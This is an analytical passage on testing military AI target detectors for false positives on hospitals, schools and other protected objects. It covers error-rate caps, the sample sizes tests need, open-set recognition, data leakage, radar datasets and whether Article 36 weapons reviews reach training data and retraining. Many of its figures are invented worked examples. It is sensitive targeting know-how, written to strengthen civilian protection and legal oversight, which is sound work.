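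A detector can meet a cap and still produce an unreliable target list. At the first threshold in the table, it would satisfy a 1 per cent cap on the share of all civilian buildings flagged, yet more than two thirds of the list is civilian. Developers can guard against this by also requiring a minimum corrected probability. If hospitals and barracks look alike in the sensor data, a strict cap may reduce recall to almost nothing, and raising the cap would only hide the fact that the data don't distinguish them.

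### The objection to pricing civilian harm

Many lawyers and ethicists would reject the cost formula outright. Distinction applies whatever an attack might achieve, and the law weighs civilian harm against military advantage only when that harm is incidental. In the formula, a large enough *b* justifies flagging almost anything. An army that badly wanted to destroy one headquarters could raise *b*, lower the threshold and use the calculation to justify accepting more hospitals on the list.

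The usual reply is that every classifier that makes both kinds of error implies some trade-off between them. The threshold of 0.95 implied a ratio of about ten to one in favour of finding barracks, and it would have done so even if nobody had stated the ratio. The only way to avoid the trade-off is to flag nothing or to have a model that never errs. Writing the ratio down lets a reviewer challenge it.

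The reply is right about the arithmetic, but it does not show that the decision should be based on the ratio. A driver who keeps to the speed limit accepts some risk to pedestrians without having decided how much a pedestrian's life is worth. Caps work more like a rule of this kind, because they ignore the value of a target, so a commander cannot use an important target as a reason to loosen them. They still imply a ratio. Moving from 0.99 to 0.997 in the table gives up 11 barracks to keep 21 civilian buildings off the list. For a targeting system, it is better to set the caps first and publish the implied ratio with them, so that the trade-off is visible.

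### Why neither method gives a lawful error rate

One method needs a ratio of harms and the other needs a cap, but neither number can be derived from the methods themselves or from Additional Protocol I. The treaty's duties apply to each attack, whereas an error rate describes a large group of buildings. An attack on a flagged hospital is not permitted just because the system flags only 0.5 per cent of hospitals. A mistaken strike does not by itself prove a breach either, because the duty is to do everything feasible to verify the target.

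Feasibility depends on the time and other sources available. The same threshold might be defensible for a list that analysts check against a hospital register, but indefensible for a weapon that attacks everything scoring above it. A corrected probability can still inform the legal judgement. If a school scores 0.95 and the corrected probability is 9 per cent, an attacker with no other evidence has strong reason to doubt that the school is in military use, so the presumption in Article 52(3) applies.

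## Testing for false positives on hospitals and other protected objects

A cap on hospital errors works only if someone measures how often the model flags hospitals, because the overall false positive rate barely reflects those errors. Suppose the invented city of 10,000 buildings has 20 hospitals among its 9,950 civilian buildings, and the model flags 8 per cent of hospitals and 1 per cent of other civilian buildings. On average it flags 1.6 hospitals and 99.3 other buildings, an overall rate of about 1.01 per cent. If it flagged every hospital, the overall rate would still be only about 1.2 per cent.

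In medical imaging too, a model's overall accuracy can hide a high rate of false positives. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models* (Kale and Bajwa, 2026) tested five models on chest X-rays, half of them with the condition in question and half without. The best model was right 70 per cent of the time overall. It found 95 per cent of cases of atelectasis, in which part of a lung loses its air, but it also reported atelectasis in 68 per cent of the X-rays without it. Another model found none of 432 cases of pneumothorax (air trapped around a lung), and it often explained its answer with a fluent description of healthy lungs. A target detector may likewise give plausible reasons for wrongly calling a building a barracks, so testers still need to count its errors.

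Some tests make it impossible to count how often a model mistakes civilian objects for military ones. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) grouped cars, buses, tanks and military trucks into one class, "vehicle", so that it could include models trained on civilian images. This suited the paper's purpose, but mistaking every bus for a tank would not have lowered a model's score.

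### Rates by class, region and sensor

A test report needs a separate false positive rate for each type of protected object, in each region where the system will operate and for each sensor it will use. Radar research shows how much the region and sensor can matter. In *ATRNet-STAR*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) published radar images of 40 civilian vehicle types, taken from a drone. They trained ten models to classify the vehicles by type and tested them first on images similar to the training images, then on images that differed in one condition.

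| What differed between training and test | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random split) | 76.4% | 96.4% |
| Radar frequency band | 60.9% | 89.2% |
| Polarisation of the radar waves | 49.0% | 84.6% |
| Steepness of the view | 21.8% | 43.1% |
| Side from which the radar saw the vehicle | 14.9% | 29.0% |
| Surroundings, from open ground to streets, factories and woods | 12.9% | 33.6% |

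Naming one of 40 vehicles is harder than telling a bus from a tank, so these figures do not predict a targeting system's error rate. But changes in viewing angle and surroundings reduced performance far more than a change of radar band. Testers should therefore break radar results down by viewing angle and terrain instead of reporting only a single rate.

Part of such a report might look like this, with invented figures:

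| Class | Region | Sensor | Sites tested | Sites flagged | Upper bound on the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Coast | Camera | 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| Hospital | Highlands | Camera | 40 | 1 | 11.3% |
| Hospital | Highlands | Radar | 20 | 0 | 13.9% |
| School | Coast | Camera | 473 | 1 | 1.0% |

The third row has the highest upper bound on the error rate even though it has no errors, because 20 hospitals are too few to show that the model rarely makes a mistake.

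### How many hospitals a test needs

If a model flags hospitals at a true rate *p*, the chance that it flags none of *n* independent hospitals is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a rate of 8 per cent and 20 hospitals, that chance is 19 per cent, so almost one test in five would find nothing wrong. The usual upper bound, at 95 per cent confidence, is the rate at which a clean result would occur only 5 per cent of the time:

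(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*

A test on 300 hospitals that produces no false positives puts the false positive rate below about 1 per cent. Showing that the rate is below 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 hospitals. If the test allows some errors, it needs more hospitals to support the same limit.

| Errors in the test | Cases needed for a bound of 5% | Cases needed for a bound of 1% | Cases needed for a bound of 0.1% |
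|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 | 4,742 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 | 6,294 |

Testers have to set the sample size and the number of errors allowed before they begin. If they plan for no errors, find one and then add hospitals until they reach 473, the model has had two chances to pass, and their confidence is below 95 per cent. A small test is also likely to fail a good model. A model with a true error rate of 0.5 per cent, half the permitted level, would flag at least one of 299 hospitals 78 per cent of the time. A developer who expects a few errors should plan a larger test.

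Breaking the results down by three classes, four regions and two sensors gives 24 combinations, which require 7,176 cases at 299 each. If the true error rate were exactly 1 per cent in every combination, about one of the 24 would still pass by luck, showing no errors.

Many regions have fewer than 299 hospitals. If a province has 40, testers can run the model on images of all of them and list the ones it flags. A planner can use that list directly, although a new image of the same hospital might give a different result.

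### Why 300 images may count as 30

The formula assumes that each case is independent of the others. Ten images of one hospital are not, because if the model leaves the hospital alone in one image, it will probably do so in the rest. Statisticians estimate the effective number of cases as

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

where *m* is the number of images per site and ρ measures how closely the results for one site agree, from 0 (no more than results for different sites) to 1 (always the same). For 300 images of 30 hospitals, ρ = 1 gives 30 cases and an upper bound of 9.5 per cent. With ρ = 0.5 there are about 55 cases and the bound is 5.3 per cent. A test without errors gives no way to estimate ρ, so the safe course is to count hospitals and not images.

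Image totals can mislead in the same way. ATRNet-STAR has 194,324 images, but Shaya (2026) points out in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* that this total counts each image twice, once in each of two coordinate systems. The radar also recorded each view in four polarisations, so there are about 24,000 separate views. For a claim about civilian vehicles in general, the number of vehicle types may matter most, and the dataset has only 40.

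Repeated images can also raise the risk to each hospital. If a satellite photographs a hospital every week and the model has an independent 1 per cent chance of flagging it each time, the chance that it flags the hospital at least once in a year is about 41 per cent. If the errors are not independent, fewer hospitals will be affected, but the model will flag the same ones week after week. A report should therefore give the share of hospitals flagged at least once as well as the rate per image.

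### A model for finding missile sites

*MilChat* (Köksal and Alatan, 2025) shows that a high score on civilian images may prove little. Köksal and Alatan trained a small vision-language model, which describes images in words, to recognise surface-to-air missile sites in satellite images. They counted an image as flagged if the model's description contained "military", "missile" or "silo". The work appeared in a journal in 2026 as *SAMChat*, and the training and test images are public.

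| Test images | Number | Flagged by the final model |
|---|---|---|
| Missile sites, easy | 15 | 15 |
| Missile sites, hard | 188 | 149 |
| Civilian scenes around city centres | 100 | 2 |

Recall was 164 out of 203, or 80.8 per cent. Köksal and Alatan report a precision of 98 per cent, but this is the share of civilian images that the model did not flag, which means a false positive rate of 2 per cent. Precision in the usual sense, the share of flagged images that show missile sites, was 164 out of 166, or 98.8 per cent. The two figures are close only because two thirds of the test images show missile sites. If missile sites made up 0.5 per cent of the images, the same share as barracks among the buildings in the invented city, precision would be about 17 per cent.

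Two errors in 100 are consistent with a true rate of up to about 6 per cent. Seven of the models that Köksal and Alatan used for comparison scored 100 per cent, flagging none of the 100 civilian images. If those images are independent, their true error rates are probably below 3 per cent. Two of the seven models never flagged anything, so their recall was zero. A test for false positives therefore also needs a minimum recall.

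Even a perfect score would apply only to scenes like those in the test. Köksal and Alatan chose points at random around city centres worldwide, so the images may include outskirts and farmland. They did not sort the civilian images into types, so the results include no false positive rate for hospitals. The missile sites were mostly in remote areas, so the model may have learned partly to tell remote places from towns. They say that industrial plants and circular fields can resemble missile sites. A hundred images of such plants and fields would have been a harder test, and a reviewer could add these, or images of hospitals, to the public images.

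The small model's lead in recall over a much larger model, with 72 billion parameters, means little because of how the test images were chosen. An image counted as hard if the larger model had failed to mention anything military in it, and all but 15 of the 203 missile images in the test were hard. The larger model's recall of 7.4 per cent, which is exactly the 15 easy images, was therefore guaranteed. The 203 images also represent fewer independent cases than they seem to, because all the missile images in the study came from 129 sites.

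The wording of the question also made a large difference. When asked to explain each image, the larger model identified 101 of 318 missile images as military. When asked whether the image showed a military area, it identified 245. This comparison did not include civilian images, and the leading question may also have increased false alarms. Testers should use the exact wording that operators will use, and repeat the test if that wording changes.

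### Searching for patterns in the errors

Rates by class, region and sensor reveal only the problems testers thought to look for. A model might fail on hospitals under snow or behind trees, and these rates would not show why if nobody had recorded those conditions. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues at TNO (2026) tried to find such patterns automatically. TNO is a Dutch research organisation that does much of its work for the armed forces.

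In the first test, a general-purpose image model classified 289 pictures of military vehicles cropped from three public videos from Ukraine. Its accuracy was 81 per cent on the first video, 45 per cent on the second and 88 per cent on the third. The average over all the pictures was about 78 per cent, which hides the low accuracy on the second video. Because all the pictures show military vehicles, the results do not measure how often the model would mistake a civilian car for one.

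Their method for finding patterns has five steps:

1. Run the model under test and mark each answer right or wrong.
2. Use a vision-language model to convert each image into a list of numbers, so that images with similar content get similar lists.
3. Subtract the average list for the object's class, so that what remains mostly describes the surroundings.
4. Group the images whose remaining numbers are similar.
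5. Show ten images from each group to a second model, which describes in a few words what they have in common.

The first test of the method used photographs of dogs. After artificial snow, rain, blur and black bars were added, the method sorted the photographs into three groups that largely matched the added faults, though it put snow and rain together. On the unaltered photographs, it left 53 per cent ungrouped. It also found a group of 14 photographs with cluttered backgrounds and low resolution, where accuracy was 71 per cent, against 90 per cent overall. A group that size would score this low by chance about one time in 23, and any of the nine groups could have done so. The finding is therefore a reason to collect more such photographs, but it doesn't prove a weakness.

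On the Ukrainian pictures, the groups mostly matched the three videos. One group contained nearly all of the second video, and accuracy on that group was 44 per cent. But the group's description, "silhouette, color, angle, background, lighting", did not mention the poor picture quality. Alblas and colleagues concede that existing metadata would have given the same information. When they added two other sets of military images, most of the 22 groups came from a single set and many had similar descriptions.

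They suggest two reasons for the difference. Vision-language models are trained on far fewer images of military vehicles than of dogs, and three videos show little variety in surroundings. Pictures of hospitals might suit the method better if they came from hundreds of separate sites. For now, a tester should first sort errors by the recorded date, place, sensor and weather. Automatic grouping can then suggest further patterns, which the tester should confirm on new images.

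### Objects that were not in the training data

Even a careful developer will leave out some types of building. A classifier that must choose among known classes will assign a building of a new type to one of them, often with a high score. Open-set recognition is the task of recognising known classes and rejecting everything else.

Safaei, VS and colleagues (2022), in *Open-Set Automatic Target Recognition*, tested this on eight vehicle types, including a pickup, a sports vehicle and several armoured vehicles. They trained their system on five types chosen at random and held back the other three. The system picks the most likely known type, then runs a separate yes/no classifier for that type and labels the image "unknown" if the score is below 0.9. In training, each image also served as a negative example for the wrong type it most resembled, a form of hard-negative training.

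In daylight images, a vehicle of a known type scored higher than one of an unknown type 98.6 per cent of the time at 1,000 metres and 92.0 per cent at 3,000 metres. In thermal images, the rate fell from 96.3 to 87.5 per cent over the same distances. These figures are averages over different choices of held-back types, some military and some civilian. They do not measure how often the system labelled a civilian vehicle as a military type at the threshold of 0.9.

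A related safeguard measures how far an image lies from the training data and rejects the model's answer when the distance is large. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), from the US Navy, the US Air Force and a contractor, found this safeguard unreliable in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*. They trained classifiers on simulated radar images with added noise, examined four of the classifiers closely, and set the safeguard to reject about 1 per cent of images like those in training.

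The method rejected every photograph of small household objects and every image of pure noise. It also rejected between 48 and 92 per cent of simulated images without the added noise, although the classifiers correctly identified at least 91 per cent of the vehicles in them. On real radar images, it rejected between 16 and 32 per cent. The classifiers misidentified between 8 and 24 per cent of the real images that it accepted as familiar. The method caught things that looked nothing like a vehicle, but the dangerous case for a barracks detector is a hospital that closely resembles a barracks.

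Some systems abstain when no class scores high enough. *An Open-Source Two-Stage Computer Vision Pipeline for Fine-Grained Vehicle Classification* (2026) describes one for civilian traffic. On pictures from a new source, it abstained on 25 per cent of minivans, up from 2.4 per cent, and few of the additional failures were wrong labels. In targeting, the value of abstaining depends on what happens to the uncertain cases. If the system sends uncertain buildings to an analyst, hospitals may still reach a list of possible targets, so testers should count abstentions separately from errors and correct rejections.

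Developers can run an open-set test on the barracks detector by leaving one type of building out of the training data at a time. For example, they train a version without boarding schools and count how many boarding schools it flags, then do the same for clinics, mosques and prisons. Suppose most versions flag 2 per cent of the omitted type, but the one trained without boarding schools flags 30 per cent of them. The developers then know that the detector relies on examples of boarding schools to avoid flagging them, and that it may also wrongly flag other walled compounds with dormitories. These figures come from the test versions rather than the finished model, but they are still the best available estimate of how often the finished model will flag types missing from its training data.

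### Civilian vehicles in radar images

Radar works at night and through cloud, which makes it attractive for targeting. But for 25 years, most research on recognising vehicles by radar has used MSTAR, an American dataset from the 1990s with ten types of military vehicle. MSTAR, which supplied the real images in the Rainey experiment, has no ordinary cars or buses, so researchers cannot use it to measure how often a model mistakes them for armoured vehicles.

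ATRNet-STAR supplies the missing civilian vehicles. In one test, Liu and colleagues combined its 40 types with the ten in MSTAR, and the best model classified 85.2 per cent of the images correctly. That figure does not show how many civilian vehicles the model classified as military. The two datasets also came from different radars, countries and decades, so the model could have told them apart by image quality or background. To test distinction properly, developers need images of civilian and military vehicles taken in the same places with the same radar.

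A network can learn to identify a vehicle from its background, which can make it less accurate in new surroundings. Shaya blacked out a square around the vehicle in every ATRNet-STAR image and trained a network on what was left. It identified the missing vehicle correctly 63.3 per cent of the time, compared with 2.5 per cent for guessing. A network trained on complete images from open ground was right 22.8 per cent of the time in new surroundings. A network given only the vehicle was right 30.8 per cent of the time, so the background had reduced the other network's accuracy. A model pretrained on about 180,000 radar images relied on the background even more, scoring 67.5 per cent with the vehicle removed.

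A reviewer can ask for the same two checks on any detector, one with the object hidden and one with everything else hidden. Each check takes one extra training run. If a barracks detector still does well with the buildings hidden, its low error rate on hospitals may depend on the hospitals' surroundings, and that rate could rise in a city with a different layout.

Shaya also examined gaps in the range of viewing angles. In one experiment, a network trained on all 40 vehicle types at a shallow angle but only 30 of them at a steep one. At the steep angle, it identified the other ten types correctly 9.0 per cent of the time, compared with 22.4 per cent for a network trained on no images from that angle. The first network labelled 89.5 per cent of the images of the missing types as one of the 30 familiar ones, apparently because it had learned to associate the steep angle with those 30.

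These vehicles were all civilian, but the same error could occur between civilian and military vehicles. Armies have good reason to collect images of enemy tanks from every angle, and less reason to do so for buses. A bus seen from an unfamiliar angle might then be more likely to be misidentified as a tank. As a simple safeguard, Shaya proposes that the system compare the known viewing angle with the nearest training angle for each possible type, and pass the image to an analyst when the difference is large.

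### Keeping test hospitals out of training

A test understates a model's error rate if the model has trained on some of the test sites, a fault known as leakage. Suppose 100 of 300 test hospitals were also among the mined negatives, and the model has learned not to flag those but flags 3 per cent of hospitals it has not seen. The test will show about six errors in 300, or 2 per cent.

Developers can prevent this by assigning every site to training, mining, threshold-setting or testing before the first round of mining. All images of a site and its neighbours should go to the same set, which a random split of images does not ensure. The 96.4 per cent at the top of the ATRNet-STAR table comes from a random split. Shaya warns that images of a vehicle from neighbouring directions are near-duplicates, so the fall to 33.6 per cent or less in new surroundings occurred partly because those surroundings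 are harder and probably also because the first figure was inflated. A reviewer can check a targeting dataset by comparing the coordinates of the test sites with those in the mining log.

Choosing a threshold can leak information too. If developers use 300 hospitals to find the lowest threshold at which the model flags none of them, a test on the same 300 will always show no false positives. They need another 300 to find out how well the threshold works.

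Repeated testing makes it more likely that a model will pass by chance. A model with a true error rate of 1 per cent has a 5 per cent chance of making no errors on 299 hospitals. If a developer builds ten such models and tests each on new hospitals, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one passes. Reusing the same hospitals is also risky, because developers learn which ones cause errors and adjust the next model to suit. In *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020), Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf similarly criticise research on MSTAR because everyone knows the test images in advance. It is safer for someone outside the development team to keep the final test set and record every use of it.

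A large pretrained model may also have already trained on the public images used to test it. Alblas and colleagues say that their model may have trained on the Ukrainian videos, which were on YouTube. Few suppliers of such models publish a full list of their training images. A test set for a weapon should therefore consist mainly of images that have never been public.

### A pass/fail test for marked medical sites

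Hospitals that display a protective emblem call for a stricter test. One way to turn Just Security's pass/fail proposal into a procedure is as follows:

1. Collect images of at least 299 marked medical sites from the regions where the system will operate, none of them used in development.
2. Take the images with the system's own sensor, at the distances and angles it will use, and record how many pixels wide each emblem is.
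3. Have people who do not know the system's results decide in which images the emblem is visible. Use those for the main test and report the rest separately.
4. Make a copy of each image with the emblem edited out. Edit a patch of plain roof in the original too, so that signs of editing do not give the answer away.
5. Add images of barracks and set a minimum recall, so that a system cannot pass by flagging nothing.
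6. Fix the model, the threshold and any later filtering rules, and run the test once.
7. Fail the system if it proposes any marked site as a target in any image, or if it misses too many barracks.

A pass shows with 95 per cent confidence that the true error rate for visibly marked sites is below 1 per cent. It does not show that the rate is zero, since a system with a true rate of 0.1 per cent would pass about 74 per cent of the time. If a system fails, the developers can study the errors and retrain it, but they need new sites for the next attempt. The result also applies only to the mixture of emblems among the 299 sites. If nearly all of them carry a red cross, testing the red crescent to the same standard requires 299 sites that display it.

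The edited copies show how much the system depends on the emblem. Suppose it flags none of the 299 marked hospitals but flags 15 of them when the emblem is edited out. The system would pass the test on marked hospitals, but snow or smoke over the roof could still put those 15 on a target list. The edited copies also give a rough idea of the risk to unmarked hospitals. Testers need images of hospitals that never had an emblem to estimate that risk properly, because armies and health ministries may mark some kinds of building more often than others.

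The test has other limits. Marked sites that are easy to collect are likely to be large, permanent hospitals with freshly painted roofs, so the collection may not include a wartime clinic in a school basement with a red cross on a bedsheet. For a sensor that works only in infrared or by radar, step 3 may leave no images, since ordinary paint does not show. Testers should then record the emblem test as impossible rather than passed. The test also cannot detect misuse of the emblem.

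A system can also pass by correctly flagging an ammunition depot but not the hospital next door. Testers therefore have to check separately whether it identifies the hospital and shows it to whoever plans the strike.

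## Whether Article 36 reaches training data

A test report on hospitals and schools can protect people only if someone who can stop or restrict the system reads it. One occasion for this is the weapons review, the legal assessment of new weapons that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires. The article covers any "new weapon, means or method of warfare" and applies during its "study, development, acquisition or adoption". A state must "determine whether its employment would, in some or all circumstances, be prohibited" by the Protocol or by any other rule of international law that binds the state. The article does not mention data, so whether a reviewer has to examine a training set depends on how lawyers interpret these phrases.

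### The wording, phrase by phrase

The list of stages means that reviews start early. Buchan (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* that the duty begins as soon as a state studies a weapon, although a review at that point can be brief. "Study" includes research done for the state by companies or universities. If a government develops surveillance software for its police, the duty begins when it identifies a military use. By the same reasoning, a model that town planners use to classify buildings needs a review once an army considers using it to find barracks. An early review is especially useful for training data, because developers can still add a class for hospitals or collect images from another province without retraining and retesting a finished model.

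"Acquisition" in Article 36 covers purchases, so a state that buys a trained detector must conduct its own review and cannot rely solely on the seller's opinion or another state's approval. This can be difficult when the seller has the evidence. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025), the researchers Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja note that companies may hold extensive performance data, but that contracts and trade secrets can prevent them from sharing it. A buyer has the most leverage to obtain this data before signing the contract.

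The word "new" in Article 36 plainly covers a weapon that no army has used before. Lawyers also apply it to an existing weapon that has changed enough, but they disagree about how much change that requires. This disagreement matters for any model that developers retrain.

A weapon is an instrument for carrying out attacks, which the Protocol defines as acts of violence against the adversary. A means of warfare, in the definition Buchan uses, is equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's offensive capability. A method is the general way a force uses either, such as high-altitude bombing or drone swarm attacks. A folder of labelled photographs fits none of these definitions. The detector trained on it might be part of a weapon or a means of warfare, depending on how the army uses its output.

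The words "in some or all circumstances" mean that a state cannot stop its review once it has found one lawful use. In the previous section's invented test report, the upper bound on hospital errors from camera images was 1.0 per cent on the coast and 11.3 per cent in the highlands. A reviewer with those figures could approve the detector for the coast and withhold approval for the highlands until developers had tested it on more hospitals there. The reviewer has to consider the weapon's normal or expected use, but not every possible misuse.

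### Who has to carry out reviews

Article 36 binds the more than 170 states that have joined Additional Protocol I, but few appear to comply. Buchan cites a 2019 article that found fewer than 20 countries were known to review new weapons. States usually keep their reviews secret, so the real number could be higher, and the figure is now seven years old.

The United States and Israel are not parties to the Protocol, but both review weapons. The US Department of Defense does so as a matter of policy, and the United States has stated that it "does not regard Article 36 as reflecting customary law". In 2016 Israel called legal reviews "the best instrument" for ensuring that a state uses only lawful means of warfare, but did not say that customary law required them.

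Scholars disagree on whether the Article 36 duty is customary law. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, say that it arguably is and so binds every state. Buchan is more doubtful, because so many parties seem to ignore the article and because the two non-parties known to conduct reviews avoid calling them a legal duty.

Another basis for a similar duty is Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, also customary law, which obliges states to respect and ensure respect for international humanitarian law. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argues that this requires legal reviews. Buchan partly agrees, but considers the duty narrower than Article 36 because it requires a review only before a state fields the weapon, and only for compliance with humanitarian law. For the barracks detector, this would change the timing of the review more than its content, since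 mistakes about hospitals concern distinction, which is part of humanitarian law. But a review just before fielding comes too late to influence how developers collect the data.

### A dataset as evidence

The case for examining training data doesn't depend on calling a dataset a weapon. It goes as follows:

1. Article 36 requires a state to determine whether using the weapon would be unlawful.
2. Because the review covers expected use, the reviewer has to predict how the system will behave in places and conditions where nobody has used it yet.
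3. A trained detector's behaviour depends heavily on its positive and negative examples.
4. Tests show how it behaved on the test sites, which may differ from the area of use.
5. If the tests leave a gap, the training data are among the best available evidence of how the detector will behave there, so the reviewer has to examine them.

On this view the dataset has the same role as ballistics data or a laboratory study of a new shell. Buchan lists these among the things a reviewer must be able to understand, along with test results and developers' training processes. He also warns that developers may have trained a system on incomplete, limited, synthetic or biased data, so that it behaves unpredictably in unfamiliar surroundings. He does not say that Article 36 requires a reviewer to inspect a dataset.

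On a narrower view, a review should judge the finished system by its test results. Article 36 refers to the employment of a weapon and does not mention what it is made from. Reviewers are lawyers, and Buchan accepts that they need not be technical experts or assess how efficient a weapon is. A good training set also does not guarantee a good detector. Suppose one detector was trained on no hospitals but flagged none of 3,000 separate hospitals in a sound test, while another was trained on 1,000 hospitals and never tested. The evidence for the first is much stronger, however poor its training data look.

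Testing should come first, as this view holds, because a reviewer can't work out an error rate from a list of training images. But leakage would make the clean result on the 3,000 hospitals misleading, and to rule it out the reviewer has to compare the test sites with the training sites. Even a reviewer who cares only about test results therefore needs a list of what the model trained on.

A system can also get good results by relying on a shortcut. Buchan notes that a system may have an excellent record of telling combatants from civilians although nobody can explain how it does so, and its compliance may then be "more luck than judgement". A detector that associates bare ground with barracks would do well in tests wherever hospitals have lawns, but would mistake hospitals for barracks in a drier region. If a reviewer counted the training hospitals on bare ground and found few, they would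 have reason to suspect this problem before the detector was used there.

A 2019 post by the legal scholar Dustin Lewis on the ICRC's blog lists sixteen things a reviewer of military AI might assess, several of which depend on the data. One is whether any component is a proxy for a legally relevant characteristic, as bare ground would be for military use. Another is "normative inversion", in which software in effect treats everyone as open to attack and so reverses the presumption that people are civilians. A classifier with only military classes would do something similar with buildings, since it would have to assign every hospital to one of those classes. Lewis explicitly takes no position on whether the law already requires any of these checks.

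Article 36 is better read as requiring a state to examine training data whenever it cannot otherwise judge how the system will behave in expected use. This will nearly always be true of detectors meant for a war zone. Assaad and Dorsey consider it almost impossible to assemble a dataset that captures every aspect of a military environment, and this applies to test sets as much as to training sets. A reviewer needs enough documents to tell what the model was trained on and what the tests cover poorly, but would not have to look at every image.

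If the developers cannot show that the system is predictable, explainable and secure, Buchan thinks the reviewer may have to impose strict conditions, such as confining it to stable surroundings or keeping it under direct human control. If those conditions would not work, the reviewer may conclude that the state cannot lawfully use the system. A supplier who withholds the training records would therefore risk receiving only a restricted approval or being refused approval.

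### Decision support as a means of warfare

Most lawyers would accept that a detector inside an autonomous weapon needs review along with the rest of the weapon. Buchan cites the Netherlands and Switzerland, which argue that a review of a missile has to consider a targeting sensor that is a critical component. He treats Israel's Iron Dome air defence system as a single weapon because there is an unbroken chain from identifying a rocket to intercepting it.

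There is more disagreement about software that only proposes targets. Buchan discusses three systems that the Israeli armed forces have used in Gaza. Lavender combines data from many sources to mark people as suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Gospel does similar work for buildings and other structures, so it is the closest of the three to the barracks detector. Where's Daddy? tracks people to their homes. According to the press and rights-group accounts Buchan relies on, human analysts check the suggestions of Lavender and Gospel, and officers make the final decisions.

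| Position | Does software that proposes targets need review? |
|---|---|
| Buchan | Yes, as a means of warfare, because it directly affects offensive capability even when people take the final decision |
| Copeland, Liivoja and Sanders (2023) | Yes; Buchan cites them for the view that such systems are means of warfare |
| Klonowska (2020) | Yes; it may be a means, but is at least a method of warfare |
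| US practice | Not necessarily, because policy requires reviews only of weapons and weapon systems |

The first three positions differ mainly in what a reviewer would concentrate on, and less in their result. A reviewer who treats the detector as a means of warfare would look at the equipment, and therefore at its errors and training data. A reviewer who treats its use as a method of warfare would look at how the force fights, for instance by generating long lists of buildings and having analysts approve them. A thorough review of a targeting system would do both.

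American practice could leave some targeting software unreviewed. A 1979 US Army document, which Buchan quotes, limits a weapon system to the weapon and those components that directly injure people or damage property. A program that prints a list of suspected barracks does neither, though it would probably need review if engineers built it into an armed drone. The Pentagon can still review the standalone program, but under that wording its policy does not require it to.

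Not all military software qualifies as a means of warfare. Buchan would exclude systems that map terrain or help aircraft and ships navigate, because they play no part in choosing targets. Whether a map is excluded depends on how it is used. If an army labels buildings by function to help its drivers find their way, and intelligence staff then search the same map for barracks, the map has become part of the targeting process. It should then go to a reviewer, who will want to know how its makers distinguished hospitals from barracks.

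Goussac and Liivoja warn against settling such cases by arguing over definitions. They favour a "functional approach", developed by the lawyer Damian Copeland, in which a state asks what a system does and whether international law regulates that function. The barracks detector helps to identify objects for attack, which the rule of distinction regulates, so it needs a review whatever it is called. This is a sensible basis for policy, but a state that wanted to avoid a review could still insist on the treaty's narrower wording.

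### Retraining

Developers rarely leave a detector unchanged after an army adopts it. Buchan argues that an existing system becomes "new" when it undergoes a material change, and that lawyers have to decide case by case whether a change is material. Modifying software that defends a state's own networks so that it can pursue an enemy on the enemy's networks is a material change, while making an AI-enabled drone lighter to save fuel is not. He rejects the idea that states have to review AI systems continuously.

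Australia takes the broader approach. According to its 2024 guide, it will review autonomous weapons throughout their life cycle, from inception through acquisition to use in service. Buchan names Copeland, Liivoja and Sanders among the scholars who support this approach. The United Kingdom's position, published in 2016, is closer to Buchan's in form but sets a low threshold, since "any change" in a system's use or capability leads to a further review.

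In an example with invented figures, an army already uses the barracks detector for decision support, with a reviewer's approval. Analysts keep finding that it lists hospitals as barracks, so developers retrain it with images of 200 of these hospitals as hard negatives. They then test it on 100 barracks, 300 hospitals and 300 schools not used in training. At the old threshold, the retrained detector misses more barracks than before, so they also try a lower threshold.

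| | Approved model | Retrained, old threshold | Retrained, lower threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barracks found, of 100 | 90 | 82 | 90 |
| Hospitals flagged, of 300 | 24 | 5 | 9 |
| Schools flagged, of 300 | 3 | 3 | 12 |

Under Buchan's test, the number of added images does not settle whether the change is material. Two hundred is a tiny addition to a training set of 100,000, but hard negatives can have a disproportionately large effect on a model. At the old threshold, the change looks like a safety improvement, because the detector does the same job while flagging far fewer hospitals and no more schools. A lawyer could reasonably call this immaterial, although another might reply that the detector now selects different buildings, and that this selection is the function that matters legally.

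With the lower threshold, the detector flags four times as many schools as the approved model, and on the same 300 schools a rise that large would be unlikely to arise by chance. The reviewer approved a system with a different pattern of errors on protected objects, so this change should more clearly count as material. But the developers discovered it only because they tested the detector on schools, where they had not been trying to improve its performance. Applying the material-change test to a retrained model therefore requires first measuring its errors on every protected class.

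If the detector had been part of an autonomous weapon, the retraining would, on Australia's approach, fall within a review already under way, and the lawyers would not have to decide first whether the weapon was new. The reviewer could check the results for the old threshold briefly and examine those for the lower one more closely. The main practical difference is who notices the problem. If only material changes go to a lawyer, the engineers will usually decide which changes are material, and they may have looked only at hospitals.

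Life-cycle review takes more work. A team that retrains every week would produce 52 versions a year, and most states do not seem to have reviewed even the first version of any system. Buchan's test avoids that work but can miss small changes that add up. If each of ten rounds of retraining adds one flagged school per 300, no single round looks material, but the error rate has risen by more than three percentage points. Developers should compare each version with the last one a lawyer approved, not just with the one before it.

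A workable compromise is to specify in the original approval what would trigger another review. Lewis's list includes thresholds for additional review. For the barracks detector, the triggers could be an error rate above the cap for any protected class, a change to the detector's threshold, or use in a new region or with a new sensor. Retraining that stayed within those limits would need only a recorded test.

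A model's use can also change while the model itself stays the same. Assaad and Dorsey cite Project Maven, which began as a video analysis tool that operators later adapted for targeting. They call this "intention creep" and argue that a system approved for one purpose may need a new review for another. They also argue that a single review before deployment is not enough for models that keep changing afterwards. That concern is most serious for systems that learn in the field, because no engineer decides when to retrain them and there may be no fixed version to test.

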